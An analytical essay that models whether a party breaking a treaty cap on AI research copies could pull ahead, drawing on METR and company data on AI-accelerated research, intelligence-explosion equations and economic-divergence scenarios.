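Neither result shows that breaking a cap would be worthwhile. Ten thousand agents are 1% of a cap of one million, so a party that complied could run a hundred such groups at once. A party that broke the cap could run a thousand groups, which helps if it has a thousand problems worth solving or if some problem needs a far larger group. Nobody has reported how long 1,000 or 100,000 agents would have taken on Navier–Stokes. The model also mattered. OpenAI started the project because a new internal model had done much better on its tests than earlier ones.

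Even in mathematics, people can become the slowest part of the research. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and reports that it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. A defector that only wanted to use the results could skip this step, but it would still need laboratory experiments to learn how a real fluid behaves where the equations break down.

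### How the edge varies between fields

Half of the two-year project was spent waiting, but this share is much larger or smaller in other fields. The table below applies Amdahl's law, assuming that the compliant party's copies think ten times as fast as human researchers and the defector's think a hundred times as fast. The waiting share is the fraction of a project that human researchers would spend waiting for experiments, and the speeds are relative to those of human researchers.

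| Waiting share | Compliant party's speed | Defector's speed | Defector's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 5.5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 1.09 times |
| 90% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times | 1.01 times |

These figures favor the defector, because they assume that ten times as many copies do the thinking ten times as fast. But spending only 10% of a project's time waiting still removes most of the advantage. Mathematics belongs near the top of the table, vaccine trials near the bottom, and AI research somewhere in between, depending on how long copies wait for chips to run their experiments.

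A defector could therefore be far ahead in some fields and barely ahead in others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar possibility for AI in general, in which it improves very quickly at work that is easy to check, such as coding and many parts of mathematics, while its effect on the wider economy grows much more slowly.

The defector may also have a larger edge if it wants to cause damage. Jones points out that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up its risks, since an attacker may need to break only one link to do great harm.

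## How far AI labour has speeded up research at AI companies

AI companies are the closest available test of how much extra copies speed up research, since nobody has yet run ten million copies on a research programme while a rival ran one million. The companies' AI labour has grown enormously in about two years, so one can ask how much faster their models improved as a result.

Anthropic has published the most figures. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post, it used ratings from its own models to estimate that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

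Most of the growth in code is recent. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by METR researcher Kwa (2026), code per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The filing uses a different baseline, so its figure of 45 is not strictly comparable with these.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

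The best evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

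Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and adds that METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of benchmarks and models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

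METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can't check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question either.

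METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the assessment's most relevant finding for judging a defector's edge, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

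### Other explanations for the doubling

Anthropic's models may have started improving faster for reasons that have little to do with AI labour. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration happened at OpenAI. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's earlier acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough yet.

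METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a role in late 2025. It disagrees about what has sustained the faster pace since then, but its reasons are redacted.

Experiment compute is another possible explanation for the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He calculates that the extra chips would bring AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

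Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both labour and research compute would make progress twice as fast, but doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure is no more reliable than METR's 80%.

### From lines of code to research

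A 45-fold increase in code does not mean a 45-fold increase in research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and AI may write longer code or code that nobody needed. METR (July 2026) says code production is difficult to map to research productivity.

Kwa tried to estimate the research speed-up for the second quarter, when code output was 8 times the old level. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. On these assumptions, research output per person is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Greenblatt's formula then implies that research is 1.77 times as fast if compute is unchanged.

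Kwa found that changing the elasticity hardly affected the result. With an elasticity of 0.5, output per person still rises 2.75 times. But this is a coincidence of using an 8-fold increase. For a 45-fold increase, his method gives 6.7 times at an elasticity of 1 and only 3.7 times at 0.5, so the newer figure is a weaker guide to research output than the older one.

The quality of the code matters too. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If 1.83 times as much code now does the same job, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code was equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase. Kwa also gives examples of barely useful code from his workplace, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. His central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive,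 though he notes that others at METR disagree.

Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up can also give misleading answers. Developers in the 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still overestimate the benefit. In a May survey report, METR (2026) explains that measures of speed probably overstate the value of AI's help, because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

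### Ten times faster or ten times as many

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubled pace. She is also at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Model capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute keeps growing as before, software must improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
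2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. This brings her to about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times. But the calculation can't show how much progress extra labour brings, because its second step assumes the answer.

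When Cotra says 10 times, she means it is as if each researcher lived ten days for every day outside, and could read, think and type ten times faster. This is different from each researcher having the output of ten people working side by side, and the difference matters for a cap on copies. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

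Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". Such acceleration avoids much of the duplication and waiting that come with a larger team. A defector running ten times as many copies gets parallel labour instead, so if a tenfold serial acceleration doubled the pace of progress, ten times as many copies would probably less than double it.

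### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other companies' records don't show the same pattern. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. When the model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

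Two companies where AI writes most of the code can report very different effects on research. This may be because people at Google DeepMind still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If each change needs some human attention, running more copies mostly lengthens the queue for review.

However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been talking about gains that came after the October report, or about help that a single index doesn't capture. For the period it covers, the measured index is better evidence than his general remark.

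In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of measure, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a text, and the loss, or log-perplexity, is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. OpenAI measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

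*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

That doesn't mean OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. The ratio is so large partly because loss fell so slowly before 2026. If it had fallen by 0.044 a year in that period, the same recent progress would have given a ratio of 3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses even though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through training after pretraining.

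*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026, on LessWrong) offers an explanation for the steep decline that doesn't involve AI labour. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and a large stock of chips all at once. This seems at least as plausible as a sudden sevenfold gain from AI labour. If this explanation is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a decline driven by AI labour should continue or steepen.

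The three companies also measure different things. Anthropic's index reflects the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves that stage out. A company that moved chips and staff from pretraining to reinforcement learning could therefore look slow on OpenAI's measure and fast on Anthropic's.

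### An exponent of 0.18

It is tempting to turn Anthropic's figures into an estimate of λ, the parallelization exponent. If effective labour rose 45-fold, the pace doubled and nothing else changed, the exponent x would have to satisfy 45^x = 2. This gives

x = ln 2 / ln 45 ≈ 0.18

With this exponent, a defector with ten times the labour of a compliant party would work only about 1.5 times as fast. But modest changes to the inputs give very different results:

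| Rise in labour | Rise in pace | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 45 times | 1.3 times | 0.07 |
| 45 times | 2 times | 0.18 |
| 45 times | 3 times | 0.29 |
| 8 times | 2 times | 0.33 |
| 2.8 times | 2 times | 0.67 |

The first three rows cover the range that METR would not find surprising. The fourth uses the code figure for the second quarter of 2026. That figure may suit the comparison better, because METR measured progress over a whole year and code output reached 45 times the 2024 level only near the end of that year. The last row uses Kwa's conversion of that code into research output.

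Even with perfect data on labour and pace, this calculation would overestimate the exponent λ. As Anthropic ran more copies of its models, the models also became better researchers. *TasteVal*, for example, found that the skill of leading models at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months. Better models and more experiment compute both raised the pace, but the calculation wrongly attributes their effect to the amount of labour.

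Other errors make it too low. Ideas probably became harder to find during the year, so some of the extra labour only kept progress from slowing. People also still led most of the research, and a defector whose copies ran all the research wouldn't have to wait for people. The exponent also combines λ with labour's weight in research effort. If labour and experiments have equal weights and σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1, an exponent of 0.18 on labour alone corresponds to a λ of 0.36.

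So 0.18 isn't even a safe upper or lower bound. The company records are evidence against the idea that progress speeds up in proportion to the volume of AI work. But they don't show whether ten times the copies would make a defector 1.2 times as fast as its rivals or four times as fast.

### An experiment that changes only the number of copies

A company could measure the effect of copy number directly by giving the same research problems to one group of 1,000 copies and another of 10,000, and recording how long each group took. Each problem would need a clear target, such as training a small model to a given loss with half the usual compute. Both groups would use the same model at the same speed, with the same tools and number of chips for experiments, and neither could see the other's work.

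If the larger groups took half as long on average, ten times the copies would double the speed, so the exponent on copies would be ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30.

To separate λ from the effect of scarce experiments, the company would add groups with 10,000 copies and ten times the experiment chips. Multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies research effort by ten at any value of σ, so the company could calculate λ from how much faster these groups worked. Suppose they were 3.2 times as fast as the groups of 1,000, and groups with 10,000 copies but no extra chips were 1.5 times as fast. Then λ would be 0.5, and the extra copies alone would have raised research effort 2.25-fold. If copies and experiments had equal weights and started in balance, σ would be about 0.65.

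Luck would play a large part in any single run. If the time to solve a problem typically varied by a factor of two, testing 64 problems would give the exponent to within about 0.1, which is enough to tell 0.3 from 0.5. With 16 problems the margin would be about 0.2, which is too wide to tell them apart.

Running the experiment's larger groups on 64 problems, with and without extra chips, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This estimate is based on OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which used about as many agents as one of those groups and cost millions. Comparing 100 copies with 1,000 might cost a tenth as much. But λ may fall as groups grow, so a result for a thousand copies could overstate what a defector gains from its ten millionth copy.

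## When a faster research pace becomes a widening lead

If λ is 0.5 and nothing else holds the work back, a defector with ten times the copies does research 3.2 times as fast as a compliant party. Its lead may still level off, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder to find (φ in the research equation) and whether better software lets the defector run still more copies.

In the simplest case, all parties start with equally good software, use every AI copy for research and keep the same chips throughout. Experiments never slow the copies down, and nobody learns from anyone else's work. Most of these assumptions favour the defector.

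### The same path at a higher speed

If research effort stays fixed and φ is below 1, the research equation has this solution:

A = (1 + (1 − φ)·g·t)^(1/(1−φ))

Software quality A starts at 1, t is time, and g is the pace of improvement at the start. For the defector, g is k^λ times as large. Everything else is the same, so the defector moves along the same path as a compliant party, only faster. As time passes, the ratio of the defector's software quality to a compliant party's approaches

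k^(λ/(1−φ))

With k = 10 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 1.8 if φ = −1 and 10 if φ = 0.5. The table shows the ratio over time if a compliant party's software at first improves at a rate of 1 per year.

| Time since the breach | Ratio at φ = −1 | Ratio at φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 years | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 years | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| Limit | 1.8 | 10 |

The defector's lead, measured in time, never stops growing. After one year, the defector has software that a compliant party would need 38 months to reach, so if the defector halted, its rivals would need another 26 months to catch up. At that point, the rivals have the software the defector had about 8 months earlier. After three years, this lag is about 25 months. These figures don't depend on φ, but the corresponding gap in software quality does. At φ = −1, a rival 25 months behind still has software 59% as good as the defector's.

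The exponent λ/(1−φ) is the return to research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is easier to estimate than λ or φ alone, because over a period of steady growth it equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple each year, which gives a return of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists other central estimates, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. At those values, ten times the effort would eventually make software 7 to 78 times as good. The example with φ = −1 has a return of only 0.25, which is much less favourable to the defector than the evidence suggests.

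The defector's relative lead in software quality gradually shrinks once the breach ends. If φ is 0.5 and the defector goes back under the cap after six months, its software is then 2.1 times as good as a compliant party's. Three years later the ratio has fallen to 1.4, although the defector is still 13 months of capped research ahead.

### When better software adds copies

So far, better software has not changed how many copies a party runs. If it lets the same chips run proportionally more copies, research effort grows with A, and the exponents add up:

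dA/dt = k^λ · g · A^(φ+λ)

Here g is a compliant party's starting pace. If every party has this feedback, the outcome depends on φ + λ.

- **Below 1:** progress slows in percentage terms, and the ratio levels off at k^(λ/(1−φ−λ)). With k = 10, λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, the limit is 10, compared with 3.2 without the feedback. With φ = 0.4 it is 100,000, so a lead that levels off can still be enormous.
- **Exactly 1:** software improves exponentially, and so does the ratio. With k = 10, λ = 0.5 and g = 1 a year, the defector's software is almost 9 times as good after one year and about 76 times as good after two.
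- **Above 1:** progress accelerates until, on paper, A becomes infinite on a finite date. Having k times the copies divides the time until that date by k^λ.

At λ = 0.5, if a compliant party would need 24 months to reach that point, a defector with twice as many copies would need 17 months, and one with ten times as many would need under 8.

Above 1, a lead that stays constant in time still widens in quality. For example, suppose φ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5, and two equally fast parties are on the 24-month path, one of them four months ahead. The leader's software is 2.1 times as good as the follower's in the leader's month 4, 3.2 times as good in month 12, and 16 times as good in month 20. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) warns of this effect for a rival a few months behind, and thinks it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

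Growing compute reduces the defector's advantage somewhat. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a company's compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of research compute. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost all intellectual work. With ten times the research compute throughout, the same equations give 7.9 months. That is 2.3 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times (the square root of ten) if compute were constant, because the slower company does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

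### A cap leaves the feedback to the defector

Under a fixed cap, only the defector's copies multiply as its software improves. A compliant party is back on the fixed-effort path.

The ratio then no longer levels off, even when φ + λ is below 1. With φ = 0, λ = 0.5, k = 10 and g = 1 a year, the defector's software is 3.3 times as good as the other party's after one year, 8.2 times after three and 26 times after ten. If both parties had the feedback, the ratio would be 7.9 after ten years and would never pass 10.

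Above 1, the effect depends on the initial size of the breach. The table uses the 24-month path with φ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5. It shows the month in which the defector's formula reaches infinity and how good a compliant party's software is by then, relative to its starting level.

| Defector's copies at the start, relative to the cap | Defector's date | Compliant software, copies fixed | Compliant software, half the feedback | Compliant software, full feedback |
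|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | month 24 | 16 | 55 | no limit |
| 2 times | month 17 | 8.5 | 17 | 136 |
| 10 times | month 7.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

In the first row, the defector starts exactly at the cap, buys no chips and makes no sudden jump. It still leaves compliant parties behind, just by running every extra copy that its more efficient software allows. With ten times the copies from the start, the defector gets there so soon that the lost feedback makes little difference to its rivals. The asymmetry therefore matters most in a small, long breach.

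### If compliant copies become smarter

A cap on the number of copies doesn't stop each copy from getting better. The column for half the feedback assumes that each doubling of software quality makes a compliant party's copies as productive as 1.4 times as many old copies. With these exponents, that is just enough for steady exponential growth. If each doubling raised productivity by more than that, the compliant party's progress would also explode, but later.

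In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden compare two ways a developer could use a doubling of its training efficiency. It could train a more capable model with the same chips, which they estimate is worth about as much as doubling the number of copies twice. If it instead used the gain to make its model run on less compute, it could run only about 1.4 to 2 times as many copies.

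If that is right, a developer without a cap would already prefer smarter copies to more copies, and a cap would take away the less valuable option. More capable models often need more chips per copy, but a party that isn't allowed to add copies will have chips to spare. The estimate is weak, though, because it is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

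Gan also assumes that better models greatly speed up the research that produces their successors. By the end of his scenario, they make research ten times as fast as at the start on the same compute. A cap on copies would leave this feedback in place. Another rule he examines would weaken it by requiring companies to do their research with an older model. The AI Futures Project gives a nine-month lag as an example.

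### More copies or more capable ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives more reason to think that the number of copies matters. Its model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI does on its share with a given amount of compute.

Making AI more efficient can't replace expanding the range of tasks it can do, or vice versa. If efficiency rises sharply while people still have to do some of the tasks, those tasks limit the pace of research. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company spreads the same compute over more work.

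Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers, each copy does as much as one of them on the tasks it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The model then gives these amounts of research, in units of one person's work:

| Tasks AI can do | With 1 million copies | With 10 million copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92,500 | 99,200 | 1.07 times |
| 99% | 926,000 | 5.1 million | 5.5 times |
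| 99.9% | 1.0 million | 9.9 million | 9.9 times |

A treaty-breaker that runs nine million extra copies gains almost nothing while people still do a tenth of the tasks, but it gains nearly the full factor of ten once people do only a thousandth of them.

In this model, AI progress accelerates on its own only if both kinds of return are above 1. This means each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the efficiency of AI and the maximum amount of research possible given the tasks people still do.

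The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and in the calibration, better software accounts for 46% of that growth. Each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The efficiency estimate relies mainly on how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen.

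The return on capability is estimated at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When the author drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. He doesn't regard the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy.

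A cap on copies restricts part of the feedback from efficiency, which is the feedback more likely to be too weak. The restriction is only partial because a copy that does the same task better also counts as more efficient. But with a return of 1.07, losing a little over 6% of it would push compliant parties below the threshold of 1 while the defector stayed above. The cap could therefore matter a great deal on this estimate, whereas on Davidson and Houlden's it might put compliant parties at little disadvantage.

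The calculation leaves out experiment compute. It also doesn't cover fully automated research, because people always keep some of the tasks.

### How much progress an explosion could bring

Davidson and Houlden start from the point where AI has fully automated AI research. By their definition, a company can then replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast. No company has reported reaching this point. They also assume that the number of chips stays fixed and that people never pause the work to check its safety.

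They ran their model many times with randomly drawn values for four quantities:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Exponent on parallel copies, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Each time software doubles, the time to the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(p(1/r − 1)). At the median values this factor is 0.97, so each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The return r also falls steadily as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits (counted in doublings), and progress then slows. In the median case, most of the extra speed therefore comes from the initial jump rather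 than later acceleration.

Forethought gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. It gives about 40% and 10% for the same amounts within four months. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, counting both software and compute. Since half of recent progress came from software, three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach without a major change in how AI works.

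They estimate how far AI is from the limits by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first such AI takes about 10^28 operations, compared with perhaps 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human efficiency would therefore cut the operations needed by a factor of 10,000, give or take a factor of 100. They then guess, with what they call massive uncertainty, that the best possible learning is 10^4 to 10^10 times as efficient as human learning, partly because people don't live long enough to train their brains fully.

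The medians also suggest that ten times as many copies would make a defector's software progress 10^0.3, or about 2.0 times, as fast. If rivals with the same AI and no cap got three years of progress in twelve months, the defector would get it in six. Making each copy think ten times as fast would speed up progress more, by about 3.2 times, because faster thinking doesn't lead to duplicated work.

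Limits to software progress also mean that rivals can eventually catch up. If the defector reached those limits after one year and its rivals after two, its software would be better for at most a year. Whether that lead was decisive would depend more on what the defector could do in that year than on how fast it had reached the limits.

### Feedback that takes time

Software can't become infinitely good on a particular date, and few people who use these equations think it will. Ord shows that the infinity disappears if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. The length of a round, which he calls the generation time, includes designing, training and testing the next system. It can range from seconds for a change to the tools around a model to decades for a new kind of chip-making machine.

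He gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the computers are 64 times as fast after four years.

A minimum generation time like this would also stop the lead from growing once both sides reached it. A defector that works 3.2 times as fast would reach the one-month minimum after about 13 months, and a compliant party after about 46. From then on, both would double their speed every month, with the defector about 31 months ahead. That lead is 31 doublings, which would make the defector about two billion times as fast unless physical limits came first. A minimum generation time therefore helps the defector's rivals most if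 both sides reach it early.

Acceleration could also stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the process very quickly until another part holds it back. If two steps of training each use half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A defector might progress very quickly for a few months and then have to wait for progress on whatever its copies do badly.

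### The case against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough evidence for sustained accelerating growth in machine intelligence. Such growth would be extraordinary, he says, and most processes that grow fast later slow down, for reasons that include bottlenecks, physical constraints and good ideas becoming harder to find. Regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, and transistor counts kept doubling only because companies greatly increased their research.

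*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, also raises falling research productivity as an objection to explosive growth. It includes Erdil and Besiroglu's reply that growth can still explode if returns to research diminish slowly enough. This holds in the equations, where ideas get harder to find whenever φ is below 1, yet progress still explodes at φ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5. The drug figures are therefore not enough to rule out an explosion. That depends on how fast productivity falls in AI research, where the measured returns are close to 1.

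Thorstad's point about extrapolation is harder to answer. An explosion requires the exponents to stay favourable while software improves by many orders of magnitude, but the data cover only a few. He cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth but implied that the world's population, now a little over eight billion, would be infinite by 2026.

He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent.

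Even if Thorstad is right to doubt that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, a defector could get well ahead of its rivals with much less improvement. In the example above, with fixed effort and a return to research of 1, there is no intelligence explosion, but the defector's software still becomes three times as good as its rivals' within a year. Parker Whitfill, however, finds it "non-obvious" that self-improving AI would secure a leader's advantage, which depends partly on how easily rivals can copy the leader.

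Measurements may not show in time which kind of growth is under way. If a party has no extra copies and its software at first improves at a rate of 1 a year, the software is 2.6 times as good after one year when φ + λ is 0.9, and 2.9 times as good when the sum is 1.1. Current measures of AI progress could easily miss that difference. After ten years, the software is about 1,000 times as good at 0.9, while at 1.1 the formula has reached infinity.

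## Whether a defector could outgrow its rivals economically

The equations for software leave out trade and imitation, which let rivals benefit from the defector's work and matter even more in the economy as a whole. To outgrow its rivals, a defector needs nearly all of the world's output, and others own most of the factories, mines and power plants that produce it.

### Constant, unequal and accelerating growth

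If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of combined output stay the same, so a country with three times its neighbour's output today will still have three times as much in a century.

If two economies grow at different rates, the gap between them widens. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. The first multiplies by 2.5 each year and the second by 2, so the ratio between them rises by 25% a year. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, with 90% of their joint output, and its share would pass 99% after almost 21 years. To prevent such a gap, the countries in the *Plan A* scenario allow AI-assisted growth only in special zones that all of them monitor.

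Under hyperbolic growth, an economy grows faster the larger it is. If it starts at size Y₀, its size after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t)

An economy's growth rate is the constant c times its current size. With c = 0.01, an economy of size 3 starts out growing by 3% a year and one of size 1 by 1% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
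| 20 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.4 | 21 |

The larger economy's formula reaches infinity in year 33, so it can describe a real economy only for a while. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, expects growth to roughly follow this pattern once AI can do both mental and physical work. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With such AI, it could use the extra output to build more AIs and robots, which would produce still more.

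When economic growth accelerates, as when software progress does, a country that stays the same number of years ahead of its rival can become many times larger. If two countries both grow by 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years and the gap is still 14 years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

Most economists don't expect anything like this. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, they mostly predict growth of a few percentage points at best. Jones and Tonetti find that automation makes growth accelerate, but only slowly, because weak links (the tasks that are hardest to improve) hold back output. Even so, governments take the possibility of divergence seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, the White House asks whether AI could separate nations as the industrial revolution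 did.

### The coalition as one economy

In the table, the two economies do not interact. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so a group of trading countries grows like one large economy.

Suppose a defector of size 3 faces four compliant parties of size 1, all on the same kind of hyperbolic growth path. The defector would far outgrow any one of them. But if the four trade freely and share their technology, they form an economy of size 4, initially growing by 4% a year. By year 24, the coalition would reach 100 and the defector about 11. To outgrow the coalition, the defector would have to start with a size above 4, more than half of the combined total.

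No country is that large. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25% of world output and China about 20%. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold during the AI transition, as Britain's share of world output once did, the United States would have about 70%, and the same increase would give China two thirds. The comparison is generous because Britain's increase took from 1500 to 1900. An alliance could get there sooner, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output. A single firm would start with well under 1% of world output.

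Davidson doubts that a defector with a quarter of world output could get above half by striking favourable deals with coalition members one at a time. Without a deal, the coalition would keep growing faster than the defector, so the defector would have little to bargain with. He adds that the United States hasn't gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

However, the threshold of one half assumes that the coalition can grow in the same way as the defector, and parties that keep to a cap may not be able to. If a country with a tenth of world output doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have half of world output in a little over three years. So a defector could start well below half and still win if the others held back for long enough. Once they dropped the cap, the defector's share at that point would matter.

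### The price of going it alone

Even a defector with more than half of world output would depend on other countries. For instance, no country can make advanced chips entirely by itself without losing a lot of output while it rebuilds the missing steps.

In Davidson's example, a country with over half of world output stops trading, and output everywhere falls to a third of its former level. The country keeps its share of world output and can still outgrow the others. If its economy then doubles every year, it returns to its old size in about 19 months. Davidson thinks a country might accept this loss for dominance, or avoid most of it by reducing its trade gradually.

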